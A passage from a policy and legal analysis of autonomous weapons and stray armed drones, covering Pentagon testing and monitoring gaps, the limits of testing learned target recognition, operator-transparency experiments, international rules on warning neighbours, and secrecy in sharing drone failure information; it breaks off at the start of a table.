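Part of the public argument is about a requirement that a human be in the loop, which the directive doesn't contain. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. But the standard in the 2023 text is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser and doesn't rule out autonomous weapons.

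### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

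We can't infer from ten projects out of more than 300 how common these problems are. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But a military would need monitoring to discover that a weapon behaves differently in the field than in tests, so the three "don't know" answers are worrying. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

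An earlier GAO report found that the department's general testing policies were not fully consistent with leading practice, which includes involving testers early and repeatedly getting feedback from users, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). User feedback is the cheapest way to find screens that confuse operators, but it is much less effective at finding screens that operators like and misread.

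### Predictability and understandability

An operator may know what a weapon will do without knowing why, or the other way round. Arthur Holland Michel separates the two in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. He defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability as the extent to which they can make sense of why it does it.

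The Harpy, an Israeli munition in service since the 1990s, looks for radars and dives on them, including radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. That rule is easy to understand, but predicting where a Harpy will strike requires knowing who is going to switch on a radar. Holland Michel similarly distinguishes between a system that performs as consistently as it did in tests and one whose actions people can foresee in a particular operation. A Harpy could match its test performance very closely and still act in ways its operators did not foresee.

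In the opposite case, a camera picks out the same tank on a test range a hundred times in a row. Its operators can predict the next result with some confidence, but they may not know what the software relies on to recognize the tank. If it relies on the muddy ground around the tank, their predictions will fail as soon as the tank drives onto a road.

How understandable a weapon is also depends on who is trying to understand it. An engineer with the logs and a week to study them may be able to explain an attack that baffled the soldier supervising it, but the soldier had to decide whether to stop the attack while it was happening.

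Bomb disposal teams mostly need to predict whether the machine in front of them will move, transmit or explode, and they can learn why later. The reason matters more to a commander who has another 200 drones of the same type and must decide whether the fault affects one or all of them.

### Why learned target recognition is different

An operator can read a lost-link rule to a controller over the phone, and both of them will expect the same turn.

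To build target recognition, developers usually train a neural network on a large number of labelled pictures. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished network turns each camera image into scores, for example 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "tractor". It contains no written description of a turret, and an engineer can read every number in it and still not know how it will score a combine harvester covered in snow. The engineer has to test it on one, and the result may change with the camera angle.

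Engineers have tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affected its score. These can expose a crude mistake, such as relying on the muddy ground, but they explain the score of only one picture at a time.

The directive's matrix of operating states suits the part of a weapon's software that people wrote by hand. A weapon with 20 states has at most 380 possible changes from one state to another, and a team could test them all. But a black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 dots can take 2^100 forms, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so nobody can test a network on every image its camera might capture.

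Even when nobody can interpret a weapon's neural network, designers can restrict it with rules that people understand. They might allow an attack only inside a certain area, before a certain time and when the network's score for "tank" is above 0.9. People can then predict where and when the weapon might attack, even if they can't predict what it will pick. The score is the weakest of these limits, because a network can give a high score to the wrong object. False navigation signals can also cause the weapon to attack outside the permitted area.

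### What tests can establish

Tests can put an upper limit on how often a weapon fails in conditions like those of the test. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large numbers of trials, this is about 3 divided by *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
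|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three thousand trials are a lot for a weapon that destroys itself each time. Even if none of them failed, a force that used the weapon 10,000 times could expect up to about 10 failures. Testers can run far more trials in a simulator, but those results are only as good as the simulated snow, smoke and camouflage.

The formula also assumes that the war will resemble the trials, but an enemy has good reason to make it different. The Department of Defense therefore requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed on new data. This is sensible because a weapon that can't be updated will soon meet a decoy it doesn't recognise. But retraining changes the network, so each update makes the earlier trials less informative. The department's directive requires further testing after changes, which will be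 harder to do properly if updates come faster.

The June memorandum also set a deadline of 120 days, or early October, for standard methods of testing national security AI. Agencies are to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the part on failures.

The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon team setting up the drone command, want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat, though realistic, is a poor place to learn how drones fail, because one that misses and disappears behind enemy lines leaves its operators with nothing to examine. Exercises would be better, particularly if the organisers deliberately cut links and asked the crews to predict what each drone would do next. CSIS also recommends experimenting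 in exercises and systematically evaluating how autonomous systems behave and where they fail.

### Experiments with transparent machines

To learn whether operators understand a machine, researchers have to put people in front of a screen and see what they do when the machine is wrong, because testing the machine alone doesn't show this.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory described three levels of information that such a screen might show. The first is the machine's goal, plan and current status. The second adds the reasons for the plan, and the third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. If a drone is about to divert, the first level might show the new route, the second the fuel leak that caused the change, and the third a 70 per cent chance of reaching the runway.

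Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a simulator. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted, so a participant who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 63 per cent of the time.

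People made better choices and trusted the agent more as the screen showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response times went up. This is encouraging because the usual worry is that a fuller screen takes too long to read. But the highest level added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

Wright and colleagues' *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) describes a second laboratory experiment, in which 60 people guided a three-vehicle convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. A route-planning agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw the reasons, and the last saw the suggestions, the reasons and the age of the information behind them.

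Participants who saw the reasons were less likely to accept bad suggestions. When the screen also showed the age of the information, this benefit shrank and people deferred to the agent more. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of the extra item. A two-hour-old report of an ambush might be out of date or still true, and a busy person who can't tell may do what the agent suggests. An operator who saw "link lost 40 minutes ago, position uncertain" could well react the same way.

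Overtrust is hardest to deal with when the machine is usually right. Gegoff and colleagues examined this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024). Participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an adviser that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. More transparency made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered reported workload. It also stopped participants from rejecting good advice from the less reliable adviser, but not from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one.

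| Experiment | Accuracy with more transparency | Workload | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better at each level | No increase | People rejected bad plans more often |
| Wright and colleagues | Better with reasons, worse again with the age of the information | No increase from showing reasons | Fell, then rose |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Better | Lower | Remained with the more reliable adviser |

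The last result is probably the most relevant to weapons, since no military would knowingly field a target recogniser that is wrong a third of the time. It also points to a problem with the method. If a machine errs once in 100 decisions, a participant who makes 24 decisions will see 0.24 errors on average, and most participants will see none. Researchers therefore make their machines unrealistically error-prone to have something to measure, but people who have just watched a machine fail several times are more suspicious of it than a crew in its fourth uneventful month.

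The participants in these experiments also directed a few vehicles from a safe room. CSIS expects future command software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones. No operator could read the reasons for every drone's actions, so the software would have to select which reasons to show, and the operator would have to trust that selection as well.

The controllers in the FAA's simulations had the simplest kind of transparency, a plan without reasons. They did reasonably well, but the researchers made sure the plan was always accurate. A better test for weapons would give operators a wrong plan in one trial out of 20, cut the link, and then ask them to brief a police officer on where the drone would come down and what it carried. An operator who said "I don't know" when that was the right answer should score higher than one who guessed.

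### The ALMA test

A test of a Swedish drone in January 2026 showed how little the people around such a weapon might be able to predict about its next move. The test was part of ALMA, a programme at the arms company BAE Systems Bofors to build a cheap munition that circles before it attacks. Uppsala-based Scaleout Systems supplied the recognition software. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

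People drew the map the drone relied on, set the parameters of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout and didn't step in. The drone did the rest, including detecting the objects, locating them and choosing among them.

Under the American definitions, this was an autonomous weapon, and probably an operator-supervised one if the standby pilot could have stopped the attack in time.

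If the drone had come down on the range before it attacked, someone with the mission file could have told a rescue crew which area it was working in, when it took off and what explosive it carried. That would have been enough to set a cordon. With the ranking rules as well, they could have guessed which vehicles to keep people away from while the drone was still flying. They couldn't have been sure, because the ranking depended on what the camera recognised, and a snow-covered lorry might have scored higher than anyone expected. A responder with only the public account would know much less, since it gives neither the type of charge nor what the drone would have done if it had found nothing worth attacking.

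The test provides little evidence about failure. TechRadar concludes that such a drone is essentially immune to jamming and that detection, ranking and targeting can run without a data link. The software may well be able to do this, but the test didn't demonstrate it because the link stayed up throughout the flight. A drone that needs no link can also still lose satellite navigation to jamming. By the formula above, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Scaleout and BAE may have flown many more trials, but BAE's account of the January event doesn't mention even this strike.

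### Predictable weapons and the worst outcomes

A weapon can do exactly what its operators expect and still kill the wrong people, which is a serious objection to making predictability the main goal. If somebody types in the wrong coordinates, as may have happened with the drones that Finland expected in May, a predictable drone will fly to the wrong town. A commander can also give a reliable weapon an unlawful order, and being better able to predict the machine's behavior would not prevent either problem.

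Predictability can even help an enemy. Gallego's worry about deliberately provoked incidents depends on an adversary knowing how the weapon will react. If a certain false signal always makes a drone turn west, an enemy who knows this can use the signal to send the drone over a village of its choice.

A third difficulty is that tests of single weapons can miss the most serious failures, in which many weapons fail together. Suppose that each of 100 drones has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object on a mission, independently of the others. On average there will be one wrong attack per mission, and the chance of 10 or more is less than one in 10 million. Now suppose instead that the drones attack the wrong object only when their shared network fails, which happens whenever there is fresh snow, on 1 per cent of days. The average is still one wrong attack per mission, but on a snowy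 day all 100 drones attack the wrong object. A tester who flew one drone at a time on random days would measure the same 1 per cent error rate in both cases.

The snow example also shows where the objection goes too far. Someone who understood why the network failed could ground the drones when it snowed. In 2003, the engineers who set the Patriot's criteria could have predicted that a descending jet might match those criteria, and the crew would have been better off knowing this. In both cases, the remedy is to learn more and to share that knowledge with the people who make the decision.

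The objection is therefore a good argument against fielding a weapon merely because it is predictable, but not against telling responders what a weapon will do. A simple timer that nobody could stop set off the explosion at Constanța, and people got clear of the pier because Ukraine could tell them when it would run out. If a learned system had controlled when and where the boats exploded, they might have exploded in a better place, but Ukraine could not have told people when to expect it.

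## What international law obliges states to record and disclose

Ukraine warned Romania about its stray drone boats 33 minutes before one of them exploded at Constanța, but it isn't clear that international law required the warning. No treaty deals specifically with an armed drone that drifts towards a country outside the war. The closest rules cover sea mines, torpedoes, landmines and unexploded shells, so lawyers for both governments would have to argue partly by analogy.

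### Sea mines and torpedoes

Mines that broke loose in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking Chinese fishing boats and merchant ships after the fighting ended. Governments responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII, which covers contact mines, the kind that explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the US State Department's text, sets a separate limit for each weapon.

| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
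|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | At most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark |

The one-hour rule also limits distance, since a mine drifting at 2 km/h can travel only 2 km before it becomes harmless. The boat that reached Constanța averaged roughly 14 to 20 km/h. Under the same limit, it would have become harmless within about 20 km of where Ukraine lost it, some 230 km short of Romania.

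The duty to give notice of danger zones covers only anchored mines. Under Article 3, a country at war must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make these mines harmless after a limited time. If it stops monitoring them, it must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger zones are, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". A neutral country that mines its own coast must give notice in advance, without that exception. After the war, each side must tell the other where it laid anchored mines off the other's coast. No such rule covers drifting mines, presumably because the drafters expected them to be harmless within the hour.

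The convention has large gaps. Article 6 excused countries that didn't yet own suitable mines and set no deadline for converting their old ones. Under Article 7, the convention applies only if every country fighting the war is a party, and Russia never joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a paper in a US Naval War College journal, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also doesn't strictly cover modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. But the paper finds that the convention has influenced custom, the unwritten law that states generally follow and accept as binding. Similar rules may therefore bind a country that never signed.

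Lawyers could argue either way about whether such rules cover a drone boat. A boat on a one-way attack is more like a slow torpedo than a mine, since it has an engine and somebody aims it at a target. But if it lost contact before attacking, it hasn't clearly "missed its mark". A drone boat that carries a gun and comes home is more like a small warship.

The convention requires a weapon to become harmless but doesn't require it to blow up, so a boat that had been jammed for an hour could lock its detonator and keep sailing. This weakens another objection a navy would raise, that a one-hour limit would let the enemy get rid of its boats by jamming them for that long. The enemy might still capture a boat once its detonator was locked.

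### The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

To decide whether Albania knew about the mines, the judges accepted circumstantial evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt, but they refused to assume knowledge merely because the mines were in its waters. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Albania was keeping a close watch on those waters, sometimes by force, and it later protested about the British fleet but not about the minelaying. The Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal comment, quotes his objection that a state cannot be condemned on the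 basis of probabilities.

Since Albania knew, it had to announce the minefield to shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court didn't derive this duty from Hague VIII, which applies in wartime. It relied on three general principles, reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016):

- "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war";
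- the freedom of maritime communication; and
- every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

The Court also considered how much time Albania had to give a warning. If the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania might have been unable to notify all shipping. But its lookouts reported the warships at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to signal to the ships. The duty therefore depends on what a state can still do once it knows of the danger.

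If a state knows that its own armed drone boat is drifting towards a neighbour, there is a strong argument that it must warn the neighbour. Albania had to warn ships about mines even though nobody proved it had laid them, so a state that armed and launched the boat itself should have at least the same duty. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over mines near Nicaraguan ports, the Court extended the duty beyond a state's own waters, holding that a state must give warning if it lays mines in any waters where other countries' ships have a right to pass.

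The owner could try to distinguish its drone boat from Albania's minefield, but the arguments aren't very convincing. It could say that the minefield was stationary and in Albanian waters, that a drone boat isn't a mine, and that considerations of humanity are less exacting for a state at war. But those considerations don't depend on whose waters the danger is in, and a country at war with Russia is still at peace with Romania. A precise warning is harder to give when the danger is moving, but a prompt one is also more important.

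Lack of knowledge is a better defence, and Ukraine's account of the Constanța boats would support it. If Ukraine knew only that four armed boats were loose in the Black Sea, it knew less than Albania did in the Corfu Channel case, but it had 16 to 22 hours to warn others, compared with Albania's two or so. A court might well decide that Ukraine knew enough to be required to call neighbouring navies. This is a prediction, because no international court seems to have applied the Corfu Channel judgment to a drone.

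The judgment also leaves open what a warning must contain. Albania could have met its duty to the warships by signalling them to turn back, but Romania needed to know how many boats there were and when they would explode. The freedom of maritime communication is largely irrelevant to a drone in the air, so the duty to warn would rest mainly on considerations of humanity.

### Landmines and explosive remnants of war

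The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets more detailed rules. The treaty dates from 1980, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Ukraine, Russia and Romania are all parties to its 1996 Amended Protocol II on mines and its 2003 Protocol V on explosive remnants of war.

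Amended Protocol II sets self-destruction requirements for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, and for those laid by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 10,000 mines, then, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 10 may still work after 120. If 1,000 do fail, the back-ups must disable at least 990. A bomb disposal team that knew when the mines were laid could use these figures to decide when to begin, but it would still have to examine each mine, because the figures are only design standards. The rules set no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up,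 only "to the extent feasible".

The protocol also requires a force that scatters mines to record the estimated area, the number and types of mines, the date and time of laying and the self-destruction periods. For mines that soldiers lay by hand, the force must also record the type of fuse and any device that sets the mine off when someone handles it. Responders at a crash site need much the same facts, but the force doesn't have to share them straight away.

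| Duty | When it applies | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Record mines (Amended Protocol II) | When a force lays them | The exact position of each hand-laid mine only where feasible |
| Warn civilians of mines that may affect them (Amended Protocol II) | In advance | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
| Give mine records to the other side and the UN (Amended Protocol II) | Without delay after active hostilities end | Security interests, while either side's forces are on the other's territory |
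| Record other munitions used or abandoned (Protocol V) | During the conflict | Only as far as possible and practicable |
| Give those records to whoever controls the area (Protocol V) | Without delay after active hostilities end | Only as far as practicable, subject to legitimate security interests |

States' duties to hand over records are therefore weakest when a responder most needs the records. A state has good reason to withhold a map of a live minefield from an enemy who would use it to get through. It has less reason to withhold facts about a stray weapon from a neutral country, but neither protocol has a special rule for that case.

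Protocol V covers munitions that failed to explode when used in an armed conflict and munitions that a force left behind. Its voluntary annex recommends recording the areas targeted, the types and approximate numbers of munitions used, and the probable location of any that failed. It also recommends passing on identifying marks and a method of safe disposal.

Neither protocol fits a drone boat well. Amended Protocol II applies to mines on land, including those that block beaches and river crossings, and excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Protocol V applies on land and in internal waters, which include ports but not the open sea. It therefore covered the boat's location at Berth 78, but the boat's timer hadn't yet run out, so it hadn't clearly failed to explode. Greece would also have had trouble using Protocol V to get quick answers about the boat at Lefkada, because even if the boat qualified,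 the duty to share records would begin only when active hostilities ended.

Neither protocol fully covers some munitions that drones drop on land. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. It also covers some devices that explode after a delay, but only if they were placed by hand. If the munitions around Kharkiv went off only on timers, they were neither mines nor such devices, and Russia had no duty under Amended Protocol II to record their self-destruction periods. Protocol V would require some record, but it might not count a munition as unexploded until its timer had run out without setting it off.

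### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban on some autonomous weapons, reminded governments in March that this is a legal obligation. However, it binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States and Turkey have not joined.

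Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, or even to tell other states that it carried one out. Governments seldom publish their reviews, for understandable reasons. A serious review describes a weapon's range, how often it hits the wrong target and what causes it to make errors, all of which would be useful to an enemy. It may also contain a manufacturer's trade secrets and confidential legal advice. Publishing doubts about a weapon would also help anyone who later sued over it.

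A good review of a drone boat should cover what the boat does after losing its link, because the reviewers have to judge whether its users can limit its effects. If it does, the owner already has much of the information a neighbour would need, and could share a page on failure behaviour without disclosing the rest of the review.

Reviews can also go out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* considers when a system that keeps learning needs a new review, drawing on reviews of cyber weapons. A neighbouring state relying on a description of the original software could be badly misled if engineers had since retrained it.

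### The Geneva text of September 2026

A group of governmental experts under the CCW spent three years on autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning material that governments could later turn into a treaty.

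The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises a July draft of the group's report, which included a paragraph requiring the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the group's chair was still trying to save that paragraph by adding clarifications. The group dropped all four terms before adopting the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

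The report kept a weaker version of the idea. The chair later told governments that the report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report also keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Losing traceability may matter more to investigators, who need records of what a weapon did in order to explain why it strayed.

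It is less clear whether the provision on self-destruction survived. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, said that states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. Neither the ICRC's list of provisions worth keeping nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions this clause. The "and/or" made it weak, because a weapon with only a radio off switch would have satisfied it, and the switch would stop working when the link failed. Unlike Amended Protocol II, the draft also set no maximum failure rate or time limit for self-destruction.

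The December draft encouraged states to share voluntarily how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, but not their findings about a particular weapon. It also called for internal systems to investigate and report incidents that might break humanitarian law, but not for reports to a neighbouring state. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated shortly before the group adopted the report that it should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

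The text isn't binding. France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty, and Turkey said the text created no new legal obligations. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Articles of War, a blog on military law, argues that the report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. It is right about the legal effect, but the judgment may be a little harsh, because later negotiators can build on a text that 128 parties could accept by consensus.

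### The November decision

The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years on autonomous weapons. Experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". By September, Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. But the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and a majority can't outvote them because the CCW works by consensus.

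The decision sets no standard for predictability or self-destruction and doesn't oblige anyone to share information. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and renewed its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the boats that strayed towards Romania. The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. In September the chair stressed that a system's capabilities count, whatever its designers intended. A boat that a person steers by camera, and that blows up on a timer after losing contact, never selects a target. But if its software can also find and attack ships by itself, it probably falls within the description, even if the operator has never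 used that function. A neighbouring state could not tell which kind of boat it was by looking at the hull.

### One drifting drone boat

Suppose a country at war loses contact with an armed drone boat at 6 p.m. The boat has no target recognition and will explode at 10 a.m. the next day. The country knows the boat is heading for a neutral neighbour's port.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What it requires that evening |
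|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel duty to warn | Very probably | A prompt warning, with no set contents |
| Hague VIII and related custom | Disputed | Possibly, that the boat becomes harmless |
| Amended Protocol II | No | Nothing |
| Protocol V | Not at sea; disputed once the boat is in port | At most, keeping a record |
| Article 36 | Yes, if the owner is a party and the boat was a new weapon | Nothing beyond the review it should already have done |
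| Geneva text of September 2026 | Not binding, and probably doesn't cover the boat | Nothing |

The owner very probably has to warn its neighbour that evening, but no binding rule clearly obliges the owner to say when the boat will explode, how much explosive it carries or what it does without a link. The neighbour could argue that a warning under the Corfu Channel judgment must include enough information for people to protect themselves, including the time of the explosion. That is a sensible reading, but the owner could answer that "keep ships away" is enough.

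The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to notify its neighbours immediately if it learns that pollution is about to damage the marine environment, and an explosion beside an oil terminal could well cause such pollution. But the convention exempts warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service from its environmental rules. States need only make those vessels act consistently with the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable.

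If the owner doesn't know where the boat is heading, it is doubtful that even the duty to warn applies. Ukraine says it was in that position on the evening of 4 June. None of these rules sets a deadline that starts when the owner loses contact, which is the one moment it can record exactly. A neighbour that is warned too late can seek compensation, but it would have to prove what the owner knew and when, and most of that evidence would be in the owner's files.

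## Secrecy and proposals for sharing information between states

Much of the evidence about what an owner knew of its stray weapon is secret, often for good reason. An enemy who learns a drone's route in advance can place guns under it, and one who learns what the drone does after losing contact can choose the best place to jam it. But a coast guard or police force needs only a few facts, most of which would be of little use to an enemy.

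### The case for secrecy

Three days after Ukrainian drones crossed into Latvia in May 2026, Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, said it was up to Ukraine whether to tell Latvia about flight paths, since these are generally "operational information", according to Khomenko (2026), in *Ukraine Offers Battle-Tested Drone Experts to NATO's Baltic Frontier After Airspace Breaches*. His remark carries more weight than the same words from Kyiv would have, because he had good reason to want the routes and resigned after the incident.

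Russia would gain a lot from knowing the routes of Ukrainian drones. Newswav's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones as Russia's jamming tech throws them off* (2026) quotes the regional governor as saying that Russian forces shot down more than 60 Ukrainian drones during one attack on the port of Primorsk in May. Even an hour's notice of a route would let the defenders move guns and jammers into the drones' path. A route also shows where the attacker thinks the defences are weak, so it stays valuable after the attack if other drones will use it the following week.

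How a drone behaves when it fails is worth keeping secret for longer than its route. A route is good for one night, but a rule such as "turn back after four minutes without a link" may be in every drone of the same model. An enemy who knew that rule could jam for four minutes and make a whole attack turn back. Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, notes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that a military might provoke an uncrewed craft just to watch how it reacts. If militaries would go to that trouble, the information must be worth protecting, but it won't stay secret for ever because they can learn it by watching. Russia has had plenty of chances to see what a jammed Ukrainian drone does.

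Sharing also increases the number of people who could leak the information. A route sent to Finland and the three Baltic states might pass through four air forces, several border guards and a dozen police control rooms, and Ukraine couldn't take it back.

A neighbour may even be safer not knowing a drone's flight plan. Russia accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, which their leaders deny, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). Russia says the drones in the May incident came from the direction of Latvia while French Rafale and F-16 fighters were in the air there, according to Butun's *Ukraine says ready to work with Baltic states, Finland on airspace security* (2026). If Latvia had held the drones' flight plan beforehand, Russia could have presented that as proof of complicity.

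These arguments are strong against handing over routes before an attack or the software at any time, but much weaker against a telephone call about one drone that has already gone astray.

### Estonia's talks with Kyiv

Estonia has mostly asked Ukraine to solve the problem itself, which requires less disclosure. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said the easiest remedy was for the Ukrainians to control their drones better. The head of Estonian military intelligence, Colonel Ants Kiviselg, advised Ukraine to change its drones' routes, according to Do Rzeczy's *Incydent na północy Europy. Minister obrony Estonii upomina Ukrainę*. Ukraine could do so without telling anyone the new routes.

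In early May, Pevkur and his Ukrainian counterpart also discussed building a self-destruct function into the drones. Pevkur said a drone seen leaving its course could be destroyed "remotely and automatically". But jamming would probably block a remote command, and false navigation signals could fool an automatic system, just as they could defeat the position rule that Romania wants for drone boats.

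A remote kill switch also has to stay secret, since an enemy who worked out the command could bring down the entire attack. But Estonia only needs to know whether the system destroys the warhead or just brings the drone down, and whether the drone could still explode if the system fails. Ukraine could answer both questions in a sentence without revealing the command.

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, worried that Russia might take control of Ukrainian drones and direct them at civilians. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. If Tsahkna is right about the risk, that is a reason to keep the control system secret from Russia, but not to withhold the warhead's size from Estonia.

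Ukraine's public offer has mostly been help with air defence. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in Tallinn on 9 June that the strikes on Russia would continue and that Ukraine could send experts to help deal with stray drones (European Pravda's *Zelenskyy explains how Ukraine can help Baltic states deal with stray drones*, 2026). He suggested regulating this in a "drone deal". A week later, Latvia's new defence minister promised that his country would intercept every drone that entered its airspace (Lrytas' *Gynybos ministras*, 2026). Interception makes it more important to know what a drone is carrying, since somebody has to decide which fields or villages the wreck may fall on.

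DSnews.ua's *В Естонії прокоментували падіння на території НАТО українських дронів* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Tsahkna was calling stray Ukrainian drones an acceptable burden for Ukraine's allies to bear in return for Russia's defeat. That position is defensible for a foreign minister, but it is less useful to someone who finds five kilograms of explosive in the grass. Kauno diena's *Estų ministras* reports that around the start of September, Pevkur announced that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia again. The spring talks had therefore not stopped the incursions, though they may have made them rarer.

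### The trade-off described by Coe and Vaynman

Arms control faces a general form of this problem. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain in 2020 why countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. To trust that a rival is keeping an agreement, a country has to see what the rival has, but this might also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the country could exploit in an arms race or a war.

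Suppose two rivals agree to keep no more than 50 drone boats each. To count the other side's boats, inspectors must visit its harbours, where they will also see the fuel stores, the guards and the gaps in the fence. If the host covers everything except the boats at one pier, the inspectors learn less about how to attack the harbour, but they can't be sure there are no boats elsewhere.

Let R be the least that a rival must see to feel reassured, and S the most that the owner can safely show. An agreement is possible only if:

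R ≤ S

Software makes this condition hard to meet. To confirm that a drone boat will never fire first, a rival would have to examine its code, so R is high. The rival could also learn from the code how to defeat the boat, so S is low. Lamberth and Scharre suggest instead regulating features outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight, payload or behaviour.

A warning about a stray drone is an easier case than an arms limit. When the drone boat reached Constanța, Romania needed to know how many boats were missing and when they would explode. It didn't need proof that Ukraine was complying with an agreement. R was quite small because the facts concerned weapons that Ukraine had already lost, and S was larger than it would have been for a rival because they went to a friendly country. S is smaller between the United States and China, or between Russia and any NATO member, because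 each side must assume that the other will study every warning for weaknesses.

### Which facts are dangerous to share

| Fact | Use to responders | Use to an enemy | Can it wait until after a failure? |
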